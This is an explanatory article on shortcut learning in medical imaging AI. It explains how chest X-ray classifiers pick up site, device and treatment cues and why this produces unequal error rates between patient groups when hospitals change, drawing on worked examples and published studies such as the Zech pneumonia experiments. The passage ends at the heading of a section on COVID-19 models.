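# Shortcut learning in medical imaging AI and unequal errors between patient groups when the data source changes

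## What shortcut learning is and how errors are compared between patient groups

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on features that merely accompany the correct answer in its training data. For example, a model meant to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays may instead respond to signs of which hospital or X-ray machine produced the image, or to a tube in the patient's chest, because these often accompanied pneumonia in training. Such a model can do well on new scans from the same hospital but fail at another. Its error rates may also differ between patient groups, especially when the misleading feature is correlated with age, sex or race.

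*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave shortcut learning its name. Researchers had already described parts of it under other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.

### How a classifier learns from labelled scans

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in the pixels of a scan and returns a probability for each condition on a list. The network that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe in *CheXpert* is typical: it takes a chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels and returns 14 probabilities, for findings such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. During training it receives 16 scans at a time, each with labels that record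 which findings are present. For each finding, the training program compares the predicted probability p with the label y (1 for present, 0 for absent) and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the disease is present, the loss is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. The program then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the loss and goes on to the next 16 scans.

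Because the formula doesn't refer to lungs, any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label will lower the loss, even if a doctor would not accept it as evidence.

Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to stand, as Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) explain in *PadChest*. The images look different because the beam usually passes from front to back, which enlarges the shadow of the heart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 1,000 scans, 300 of them from a portable machine. Pneumonia is present in 200 of those 300 scans but in only 70 of the other 700. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk of 27% has an average loss of 0.58. A model that has learned to recognise only the machine, and nothing about pneumonia, reduces the loss to 0.42 by predicting 67% for portable scans and 10% for the rest.

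The look of the portable machine is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and may stop predicting the label elsewhere. Models learn a shortcut because of the association between the cue and the label, which is called a spurious correlation. This correlation can be more than chance. Patients on the portable machine are sicker at this hospital, but because of how the hospital works rather than what pneumonia looks like. Moving the model to a clinic that X-rays everyone with a portable machine would create a distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The machine-only model would then give every patient at the clinic a 67% chance of pneumonia.

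A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates why a network might learn to recognize the machine that produced an image instead of the disease. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape would have worked equally well in training, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended answer.

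The rule a network finds depends largely on which one is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training algorithms favour simple functions, and that with the loss shown above, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. More data rarely solves the problem, because a larger dataset collected in the same way usually contains the same correlations.

An internal test uses unseen images from the training hospitals, where the spurious correlation still holds, so a model that recognises machines can pass it. An external test uses images from other hospitals and is more likely to expose the shortcut. It can still miss the shortcut if those hospitals use their portable machines in the same way as the training hospitals.

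### Cues from hospitals, treatments and patients

The portable machine belongs to a broad class of site and device cues. These include acquisition factors (the machine, its software, the exposure, the view) and anything else that marks where a scan came from. In *MIMIC-CXR*, their account of a public collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe text burned into the pixels. Reviewers who checked the images for private information found labels such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit), a strong hint about how sick the patient is. Portable examinations make up about a third of that dataset. Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia model could recognise the hospital system a scan came from.

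A model can also use traces of treatment as shortcuts. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a chest drain, so drains and the label "pneumothorax" tend to occur together. Because doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis, a model that relies on it may miss a patient whose lung has just collapsed and who has no drain yet, which is when detection is most useful. The model could also report a pneumothorax that isn't there. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) includes a sample report of a patient with a drain still in place and no pneumothorax. Such traces are common, and 56.4% of examinations in the CheXpert training data mention a support device of some kind. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) adds the examples of pacemakers and defibrillators, which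 a model can use as a proxy for chronic heart disease.

It is harder to judge whether a model's use of demographic attributes such as age, sex and race is a shortcut. A portable machine doesn't cause pneumonia, but age and sex can be real risk factors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of breast cancer, which is more common in women, and melanoma, which is more common in people with lighter skin. A model that ignored such differences might be less accurate, but one that relies on them too heavily is likely to fail atypical patients, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma. The link between age and disease in a dataset also mixes biology with local habits, such as which patients doctors send for a scan. The biological part should hold at the next hospital, but the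 rest may not, and you can't tell from the images alone how much of the link is biological.

This difficulty has produced two definitions of a shortcut. The older, broader definition counts any reliance on a non-causal cue. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this sense when it describes correlations that exist in the data but have "no real clinical basis". Brown and colleagues propose a narrower definition for attributes that may be partly causal, in which a shortcut is an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance. Suppose that removing age information from a model halves the difference in error rates between old and young patients. The model was using age as a shortcut if overall accuracy barely changes, but if accuracy falls sharply, much of the age information it used was useful.

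Researchers can test the narrower definition without first settling what causes the disease, and Brown and colleagues did so in experiments that varied how much age information a model contained. But the definition does not specify what "considerably" means, so two hospitals could reach different verdicts on the same model. It also covers only cues that affect fairness. A portable-machine cue that raised errors equally for everyone would be a shortcut only under the broader definition. Under either definition, showing that a model's internal features contain a patient's age or race does not establish shortcut learning, because the model may not use that information.

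### Error rates for two groups

A disease model gives each image a score, and the system calls the image positive if the score is at or above a chosen value, called the decision threshold or operating point. The table below shows invented results for two patient groups of 1,000 people each, with the same threshold for both.

| | Ill, called positive | Ill, called negative | Healthy, called positive | Healthy, called negative | False negative rate | False positive rate |
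|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 20% | 10% |
| Group B | 60 | 40 | 27 | 873 | 40% | 3% |

The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the model calls negative, here 20 of 100 in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it calls positive, here 90 of 900 in group A and 27 of 900 in group B. Medical papers often report the complements of these rates, sensitivity and specificity. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a specified error rate. In this example, the gap is 20 percentage points for false negatives, which are more common in group B, and 7 points for false positives, which are more common in group A. Yang and colleagues compare groups on the rate that measures missed illness, while Brown and colleagues combine both types of error.

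Many papers summarise performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machine-only model from the earlier example would reach an AUROC of about 0.80 at its own hospital, so a model can score fairly well using only a shortcut. At the clinic where everyone has a portable scan, its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

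AUROC can hide the problem in the table because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, both rows have an AUROC of about 0.93. The model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives lower scores to everyone in group B, so using the same threshold for both groups misses disease twice as often in group B.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of disease. If a calibrated model assigns patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them are ill. In the table, 10% of each group is ill. If the predicted risks averaged 10% in group A and 6% in group B, the model would understate the risk in group B. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model cannot in general have both calibration and equal error rates. Yang and colleagues saw this tension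 in the models they trained.

Chest X-ray datasets include the label "No Finding", which the CheXpert software assigns when the report contains no positive or uncertain mention of a pathology. For this label, "positive" means apparently healthy, so underdiagnosis, or calling an ill patient healthy, is a false positive for "No Finding" but a false negative for a label such as "pneumonia". A high false positive rate in one study and a high false negative rate in another can therefore reflect the same harm.

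### The public chest X-ray datasets

Much of the evidence comes from five public datasets.

| Dataset | Place | Images | Patient attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 377,110 | Age, sex, race |
| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 224,316 | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance, body mass index |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | Age, sex |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,868 | Age, sex |
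| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi, Vietnam | 15,000 or more | Age, sex |

Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so audits by race on these datasets depend on two American hospitals. Black patients account for 15.6% of the MIMIC-CXR images that Yang and colleagues used and 5.4% of the CheXpert images. Rafferty and Rajan list age and sex as unavailable for MIMIC-CXR, but Yang and colleagues report both. The two papers probably differ because these details are in linked hospital records and not in the image files. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), an expanded release of Stanford's CheXpert data, gives each patient's insurance status as of February 2024, but the X-rays date from 2002 to 2017, so a patient's status may have been different when the X-ray was taken.

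The datasets also differ sharply in their patient populations. In the versions that Yang and colleagues analysed, 10% of CheXpert images and 54% of NIH images are labelled "No Finding". Patients aged 80 or over account for 0.9% of NIH images and 22.6% of PadChest images. Moving a model from one dataset to another therefore involves a large distribution shift, apart from any difference in scanners.

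In the four largest datasets, software extracted most of the labels from the written reports, rather than radiologists assigning them by looking at the images. The CheXpert labeller searches the summary of a report for phrases that name a finding and applies rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, it classifies "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. It then combines the mentions into one label per finding. PadChest is a partial exception because physicians labelled 27% of its reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those labelled the rest.

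Chambon and colleagues compared the CheXpert labeller with radiologists using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. The software scored 0.92 against radiologists who read the reports. Against radiologists who looked at the images, it scored 0.35, with uncertain labels counted as positive. This suggests that the software labels reports well, but a report is an imperfect record of what an image shows. Rafferty and Rajan are more critical of the software itself. They asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. In 64 of the 70 disputed CheXpert cases, the written report matched the radiologist's reading rather than the label. Their sample was small and gave rare, error-prone labels the same weight as common ones, so the overall error rate across the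 datasets is probably lower.

Studies of underdiagnosis depend on the "No Finding" label. Of the 14 labels, the CheXpert software extracted this one least accurately in the test by Irvin and colleagues, although the radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's review accepted 75% to 85% of the "No Finding" labels they saw. Every error rate above counts disagreements between a model and a label, so if wrong labels are more common in one patient group than in another, a fairness gap can appear even when the model reads both groups' scans equally well.

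## How a shortcut produces unequal errors after a change of hospital: the theory

The machine-only model of the previous section was an extreme case. A realistic model bases its score on both a shortcut and real signs of disease. To see why such a model may miss more illness in one patient group than in another, we need to know what score training pushes it towards for a given image, and what happens when the patients change but the model keeps scoring images the same way.

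### Why scores follow the disease rate in the training data

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied training with no fairness requirement. They proved that a model whose loss is close to the lowest achievable value is approximately calibrated within each group, even if group membership was not an input.

The argument is simplest when the loss is the squared difference between score and label. The ideal score for an image is then the true frequency of disease among patients in the same group with the same image. The model's excess loss, meaning the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the ideal score, equals the average squared distance between the two scores. If that distance is small, then disease must occur in roughly 30% of the patients in a group who received a score of 30%. For a group that makes up a share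 q of the data, Liu and colleagues give the bound

calibration error in the group ≤ 2 √(excess loss / q)

The loss used in the previous section has a similar bound with a different constant.

Liu and colleagues had attributes such as race and gender in mind, but the theorem holds for any grouping. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) applies it to shortcuts by grouping X-rays according to whether they show a chest drain. Ordinary training calibrates the model's predictions for each group to that group's prevalence, the share of its patients in the training data who have the disease. Calibration does not make a model good, since even the machine-only model was perfectly calibrated at its own hospital.

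The theorem compares the model with an ideal score that takes the group into account, so it has most force when a network can recognise the group from the image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express this condition with a standard identity:

P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

If the image reveals a patient's group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, it applies the same blend of the groups' rules to every patient. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patient attributes and found AUROCs of at least 0.92 for age, race and sex on two chest X-ray datasets, but only 0.64 for sex from photographs of the retina. Chest X-rays therefore contain enough information about these attributes for a model to learn separate rules.

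Suppose that a network can recognise the machine, and that disease looks the same on both machines. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal score in terms of odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p):

odds of disease = strength of the image evidence × odds of disease in that cue group during training

The strength of the evidence, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the remaining features of the image are in an ill patient than in a healthy one. The shortcut contributes the training odds, which are the same for every image from a given machine and stay in the model when it moves to another hospital.

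If the prevalence for that machine is different at the new hospital, a simple formula corrects the score:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

For example, a score of 30% from a model trained at a prevalence of 40% becomes 6.7% at a prevalence of 10%. Kina and Petersen base a remedy for shortcuts on an equivalent formula for probabilities, which they credit to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker.

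### A worked example with two machines

An invented hospital has 1,000 scans, 200 from a portable machine and 800 from a fixed one. Prevalence is 40% on the portable machine and 10% on the fixed one, so there are 80 ill patients on each. A single number x summarises everything in the image except which machine took it. It follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. The likelihood ratio for illness is then exp(2x − 2), which equals 1 at x = 1, where the evidence favours neither illness nor health.

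With a decision threshold of 0.3, the model calls an image positive when the odds reach 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The odds start at 0.67 for an image from the portable machine, so evidence with a strength of 0.64 is enough. They start at 0.11 for an image from the fixed machine, so the evidence must have a strength of 3.86.

| | Portable machine | Fixed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Training prevalence | 40% | 10% |
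| Lowest x that the model calls positive | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| False negative rate | 11% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Although the AUROCs are equal, the model misses more than three times as large a share of ill patients on the fixed machine as on the portable one. On the portable machine, it calls some images positive even when the evidence slightly favours health.

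At the training hospital, the shortcut reduces both kinds of error, so the model that uses it would do better in an internal test. A model without information about the machine would classify a patient as ill whenever x reached 1.41. It would miss 28% of ill patients and raise false alarms for 8% of healthy ones. The model with the shortcut misses 24% and raises false alarms for 7%.

Now divide the patients into two groups, A and B, that use the machines in the same way. Half of the ill patients in each group have a portable scan, so the model misses 24% of both, and an audit by patient group finds no gap. At a new hospital, however, 70% of the ill patients in group A have portable scans, against 30% in group B. Perhaps more of group A arrive through the emergency department. The false negative rates become

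group A: 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 37% = 19%
group B: 0.3 × 11% + 0.7 × 37% = 29%

Neither the model nor the appearance of the disease has changed. The gap between the groups' false negative rates is the difference in their machine use (40 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in false negative rates between machines (26 points), or about 10 points. It would be zero if the groups used the machines in the same proportions or if the model had the same false negative rate on both machines.

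False positives shift in the opposite direction. If healthy patients divide between the machines as the ill ones do, the model raises false alarms for 17% of healthy patients in group A and 10% in group B. Replacing it with the model that ignores the machine, at the same threshold, would close both gaps. Group B's false negative rate would fall only from 29% to 28%, while group A's would rise from 19% to 28%, though group A would also have about half as many false alarms. So removing a shortcut can equalise error rates mostly by causing the model to miss more ill patients in one group.

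### Three routes to unequal errors

In the example, the patient's group was associated with a separate cue, the machine. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes the general case, in which a shortcut is associated with a demographic attribute and its failures can appear as worse performance for an underrepresented group. Kina and Petersen likewise note that a shortcut unrelated to demographics can cause demographic gaps. Such gaps are easy to overlook because they may be absent at the training hospital and appear only when another hospital assigns patients to machines differently.

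The cue can also be a patient attribute, such as age. If the prevalences of 40% and 10% belong to older and younger patients, and the model can recognise age, it will miss 11% of ill older patients and 37% of ill younger ones. This gap already exists at the training hospital, so an internal audit by age can find it. Moving the model does not necessarily widen the gap, but it can remove the justification for it. If younger patients at the new hospital are ill as often as older ones, their lower scores no longer reflect a lower risk.

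Finally, a change of equipment may degrade one group's images more than another's. Suppose a new hospital's exposure settings give poorer contrast in larger patients, and the average x among those who are ill falls from 2 to 1.5. The model would then miss 24% of them instead of 11% on the portable machine, and 57% instead of 37% on the fixed machine. This kind of gap can arise without a shortcut, although in this example the low starting odds on the fixed machine make the increase larger there. AUROC within each machine distinguishes this change from one that affects only the assignment of patients to machines. For the larger patients, it falls from 0.92 to 0.86 in the first case and stays at 0.92 in the second.

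Several mechanisms can operate at once. The gap in errors between two groups can also widen either because one group's errors rise or because the other's fall, so Yang and colleagues break the change down by group when they test models at new hospitals.

### Unequal errors without a shortcut

A group with few training cases may get less accurate scores because the network has few examples from which to learn how disease looks in that group. This is consistent with the bound from Liu and colleagues. For the same excess loss, the bound is about three times as loose for a group that makes up 5% of the data as for one that makes up half. The bound is only an upper limit, so a small group's scores won't necessarily be poorly calibrated.

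Biased labels can also cause unequal errors. Suppose the labels miss a quarter of the ill patients in one group. For images with a true risk of 36%, only 27% of that group's labels will be positive. A model that recognises the group learns to predict 27%, which is below the 30% threshold, so it calls the image negative. If the model cannot recognise the group, and the two groups are equally large, it learns the average of 27% and 36%, or 31.5%, and still calls the image positive.

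Jones and Glocker tested this reasoning on 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, covering chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They changed a random 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on the original labels. Where the attribute was hard to recognise (an AUROC below 0.9), accuracy showed no statistically significant fall. Where it was easier to recognise, as was every attribute they tested in chest X-rays, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group and was mostly maintained for the other. An ordinary audit, unlike this experiment, may have only labels with the same bias as the training data, and so overlook many of the patients whom the model misses.

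Unequal errors can also occur with correct labels and plenty of data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally has unequal error rates when groups differ in prevalence or in case mix, the range of patients and disease stages in each group. For example, if clear images carry a 60% risk of disease and faint ones a 20% risk, a perfectly calibrated model with a threshold of 0.3 classifies the clear ones as positive and the faint ones as negative. If group A has 100 of each, 80 of its patients are ill and the model misses 20, or 25%. If group B has 50 clear images and 150 faint ones, 60 of its patients are ill and the model misses 30, or 50%, even though it treats identical images the same way and uses no information about the group.

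In the age example, if older patients really are ill four times as often as younger ones at every hospital where the model is used, even the ideal score produces false negative rates of 11% and 37% at a shared threshold of 0.3. The error rates alone are therefore not enough to tell whether age is acting as a shortcut or a real risk factor.

Pfohl and colleagues describe one case in which error rates are automatically equal across groups. The groups must differ only in how common the disease is, and the model must not use group membership. The model that ignored the machine met the second condition, so it missed 28% of ill patients on both machines. Chest X-ray models will often fail to meet it because the images reveal so much about the patient.

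To separate case mix from other causes, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to resemble a group, for example in its mix of images, and then comparing its error rate with the group's. If the difference disappears, case mix may explain it. But they warn that the comparison cannot always distinguish an expected difference from one caused by a poorly fitted model. A model that has learned little about a rare kind of image will do badly on it in every group, so reweighting removes the difference even though more training data might have helped the group that has most of those images.

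### Causal diagrams of dataset bias

Researchers use causal diagrams to separate these explanations. A diagram has a point for each variable, such as the disease, the image and the label, and arrows from causes to effects. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, used such diagrams to sort distribution shifts by what changes between hospitals:

- Population shift: the patients differ, for instance in age or diet.
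- Prevalence shift: the disease is more or less common.
- Manifestation shift: the disease affects the body differently.
- Acquisition shift: different machines or settings record the same body differently.
- Annotation shift: doctors or software label the same image differently.

The diagram affects which corrections make sense. If only prevalence changes, a formula like the one above can repair the scores. Castro and colleagues find no general repair for manifestation or annotation shift without strong assumptions. To decide whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, they suggest checking whether a digital edit of the image could have changed the label. An edit could change a radiologist's visual grade but not a biopsy result. Labels from written reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

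The way researchers choose images can create a correlation that doesn't exist among patients. Suppose a research team keeps only X-rays that show a chest drain, a pneumothorax or both. Every X-ray in the dataset without a drain then shows a pneumothorax, so the absence of a drain becomes a cue for the disease. Castro and colleagues describe the general problem, which arises when both the image and the label affect whether a case enters the dataset.

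In *No Fair Lunch* (2023), Jones, Castro and colleagues add patient attributes to the diagrams. They divide the image into features caused by the disease and features that reveal the attribute. They call a dataset unbiased if the attribute features don't help predict the label once the disease features are known. Three kinds of link can break this condition, and a model should use or ignore each kind depending on the case.

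| Link from the attribute | Example of a link to use | Example of a link to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| To how common the disease is | Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts disease rates by race |
| To how the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage |
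| To how people or software label it | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Labelling software works better on reports in one language than in another |

Attribute features don't have to be anatomical. If the attribute is the patient's location and hospitals use different scanners, the traces each scanner leaves in its images count as attribute features. To decide whether a model should use a link, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model in use in an unbiased setting and asking whether the link would still exist there.

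They emphasise that the two examples in each row can produce exactly the same patterns in the data, so no statistical test on the images and labels can tell them apart. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge about the hospital and the disease, and an ethical judgement about which differences a model should reflect. The argument also implies a limit on fairness methods, because each method assumes something about the cause of the bias and may do harm if the cause is different.

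Some methods remove a patient attribute from a model's internal features. A theorem in Jones and Glocker's primer shows that this discards useful information if new patients follow the same pattern as the training patients, because an ideally trained model keeps the attribute only if it helps to predict the training labels. Removal can avoid this loss only if the correlation between the attribute and the labels is absent from the new data. The theorem assumes unlimited training data, but it helps explain why these methods have shown no consistent benefit in tests on the original hospital's patients.

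The more recent *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes differently, into four paths from a sensitive attribute to the image. One path covers both undersampled groups and groups in which the disease really is more or less common. This loses a distinction that Jones and colleagues make, which matters because researchers may want to correct the sampling but preserve a real difference in risk.

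Other researchers try to identify the type of shift from data. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for distinguishing a change in prevalence from a change in the images, because corrections for acquisition shift fail when the change is in prevalence. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, estimated how much each cause contributed to performance gaps when models outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on scans from four centres with seven annotators. They measured performance as the overlap between the model's outlines and the annotators'. On average, differences in labelling accounted for a change in overlap of 7.4 percentage points between annotators, and differences in acquisition accounted for 6.5 points between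 centres. The spread around both averages was larger than the averages, so the main cause probably varies a lot from case to case.

### Which fairness measures survive a change in prevalence

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, examined a shift in which the disease becomes more or less common within each patient group, but what ill patients and healthy patients look like within each group does not change. They proved that each group's false negative rate, false positive rate and AUROC then stay the same. A model with equal error rates across groups at the first hospital will therefore still have them at the second.

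A model's score depends only on the image and, in some systems, the patient's group. If the ill members of a group have the same distribution of images as before, they also receive the same distribution of scores, so the same share of them falls below the threshold. The same reasoning applies to healthy members. A change in prevalence therefore does not by itself change how the model scores ill or healthy patients.

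Other measures do change with prevalence. Group A in the first table of the previous section had a false negative rate of 20%, a false positive rate of 10% and a prevalence of 10%. The model called 17% of that group positive, and 47% of those positive patients were ill. If prevalence rises to 30% and the error rates stay the same, the model calls 31% positive, and 77% of them are ill. So if prevalence changes differently in two groups, equal shares of positive results will usually become unequal, and a positive result may come to indicate a different probability of illness in each group. The scores will also be miscalibrated until someone corrects them separately for each group. In a simulation by Asiaee and Aryan, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 as prevalence changed, while the gap in the share of positive results grew from almost zero to more than 0.2.

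The two-machine example is consistent with the theorem, even though the false negative rates of groups A and B changed at the new hospital. The theorem applies only if ill members of each group produce the same range of images as before. The look of the machine is part of the image, so this condition fails when more of group A's ill patients have portable scans. The condition still holds within each combination of patient group and machine, where the false negative rates remain at 11% and 37%. Auditors who report errors by both group and machine could therefore predict the new gap from the new hospital's pattern of machine use, provided that nothing else has changed.

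In practice, several things often change together. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) give the example of a new device that produces different images and also reaches different patients. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones. Using statistical tests, they found that the two sets of cases differed in the patients' ages, in how common some conditions were among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images even after accounting for age, sex and condition. The last difference violates the assumption behind the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee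 that equal accuracy in the United States would carry over to Colombia.

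## Tests at other hospitals: models that recognise the site or the machine

According to the theory, a network will use the hospital or the machine as a cue if it can identify either from the image and disease is more common at one site than another. Researchers have checked both conditions on real X-rays, mostly by training models at some hospitals and testing them at others.

### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

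Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Pneumonia labels were roughly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other two.

| Hospital system | Images | Patients | Mean age | Images with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
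| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They tested each network on images from patients they had left out of training, and on the Indiana images as an external test. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

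| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on images from only one of the large hospital systems did significantly worse on images from the other. They also scored lower at Indiana, but this could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on images from both systems had the largest drop, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana.

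The unusual figure is the internal score of 0.931, which the network achieved on the two training hospitals together. It scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on each alone, and did slightly better at Indiana than at either of them. With thresholds set to catch about 95% of the pneumonia in each test, it raised false alarms for 77% of healthy patients at both Indiana and NIH.

The pooled score is so high because AUROC compares every ill patient with every healthy one, including patients from different hospitals. In the combined data, about 73% of these pairs consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy patient from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by disease prevalence at their hospital, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861.

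This doesn't yet prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned how the two hospitals differ, yet it reached 0.862 on the pooled test. It may have given Mount Sinai patients higher scores because they were sicker. The network trained on both hospitals was more accurate, as you would expect if it had also learned to recognise the hospital, but better recognition of pneumonia could in principle have contributed.

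Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital system, because the network could also identify it from many other parts of the image. The researchers divided the network's view of each image into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

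By the formula for training odds in the previous section, a network that made full use of this information would give a Mount Sinai image about 43 times the odds of pneumonia that it would give an NIH image with the same signs of disease.

A model trained and used at one hospital can still have this problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so the department was a useful cue. The researchers found out why the task was so easy only after looking through the images by hand. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

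The problem also occurs outside chest imaging. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported it for a model that detects broken hips, in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*.

### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

In their most convincing experiment, Zech and colleagues controlled the spurious correlation themselves. They drew five samples from the NIH and Mount Sinai data, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, equal in males and females. The samples differed in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each sample and tested it on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images.

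The middle column below is a calculation of what a rule that knew only the hospital would score on patients with the same prevalences.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, internal AUROC | Network, AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
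| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on internal test data and on data from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the internal score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall.

Ordinary comparisons between hospitals mix several differences, such as the equipment, the patients and the way software labels the reports. Here the hospitals, labelling methods, network design and sample size stayed the same, so none of them can explain why the gap was absent in one sample and large in another. The gap also appeared whichever hospital had more pneumonia. If Mount Sinai's images had been easier to learn from, making pneumonia more common at NIH should not have raised the internal score too.

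The evidence is stronger for an inflated internal score than for real harm at Indiana, because the 95% confidence intervals for the Indiana scores are wide and overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced sample, 0.552 to 0.730 for the first row). In the first row, 99% of the ill patients came from Mount Sinai, so the network was trained on almost no examples of pneumonia from NIH equipment. This could account for some of the lower scores at Indiana.

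The experiment helps to explain how adding a second hospital's data can make a model worse. The extra images give a network more examples of disease, but if prevalence differs between the hospitals, the network can also use the hospital as a cue for disease. The added data can therefore improve or worsen its performance. In the natural data, where prevalence differed greatly, the network trained on both hospitals still had the highest score of the three networks at Indiana, although the small number of pneumonia cases there makes the ranking uncertain.

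### COVID-19 models with separate sources for ill and healthy patients

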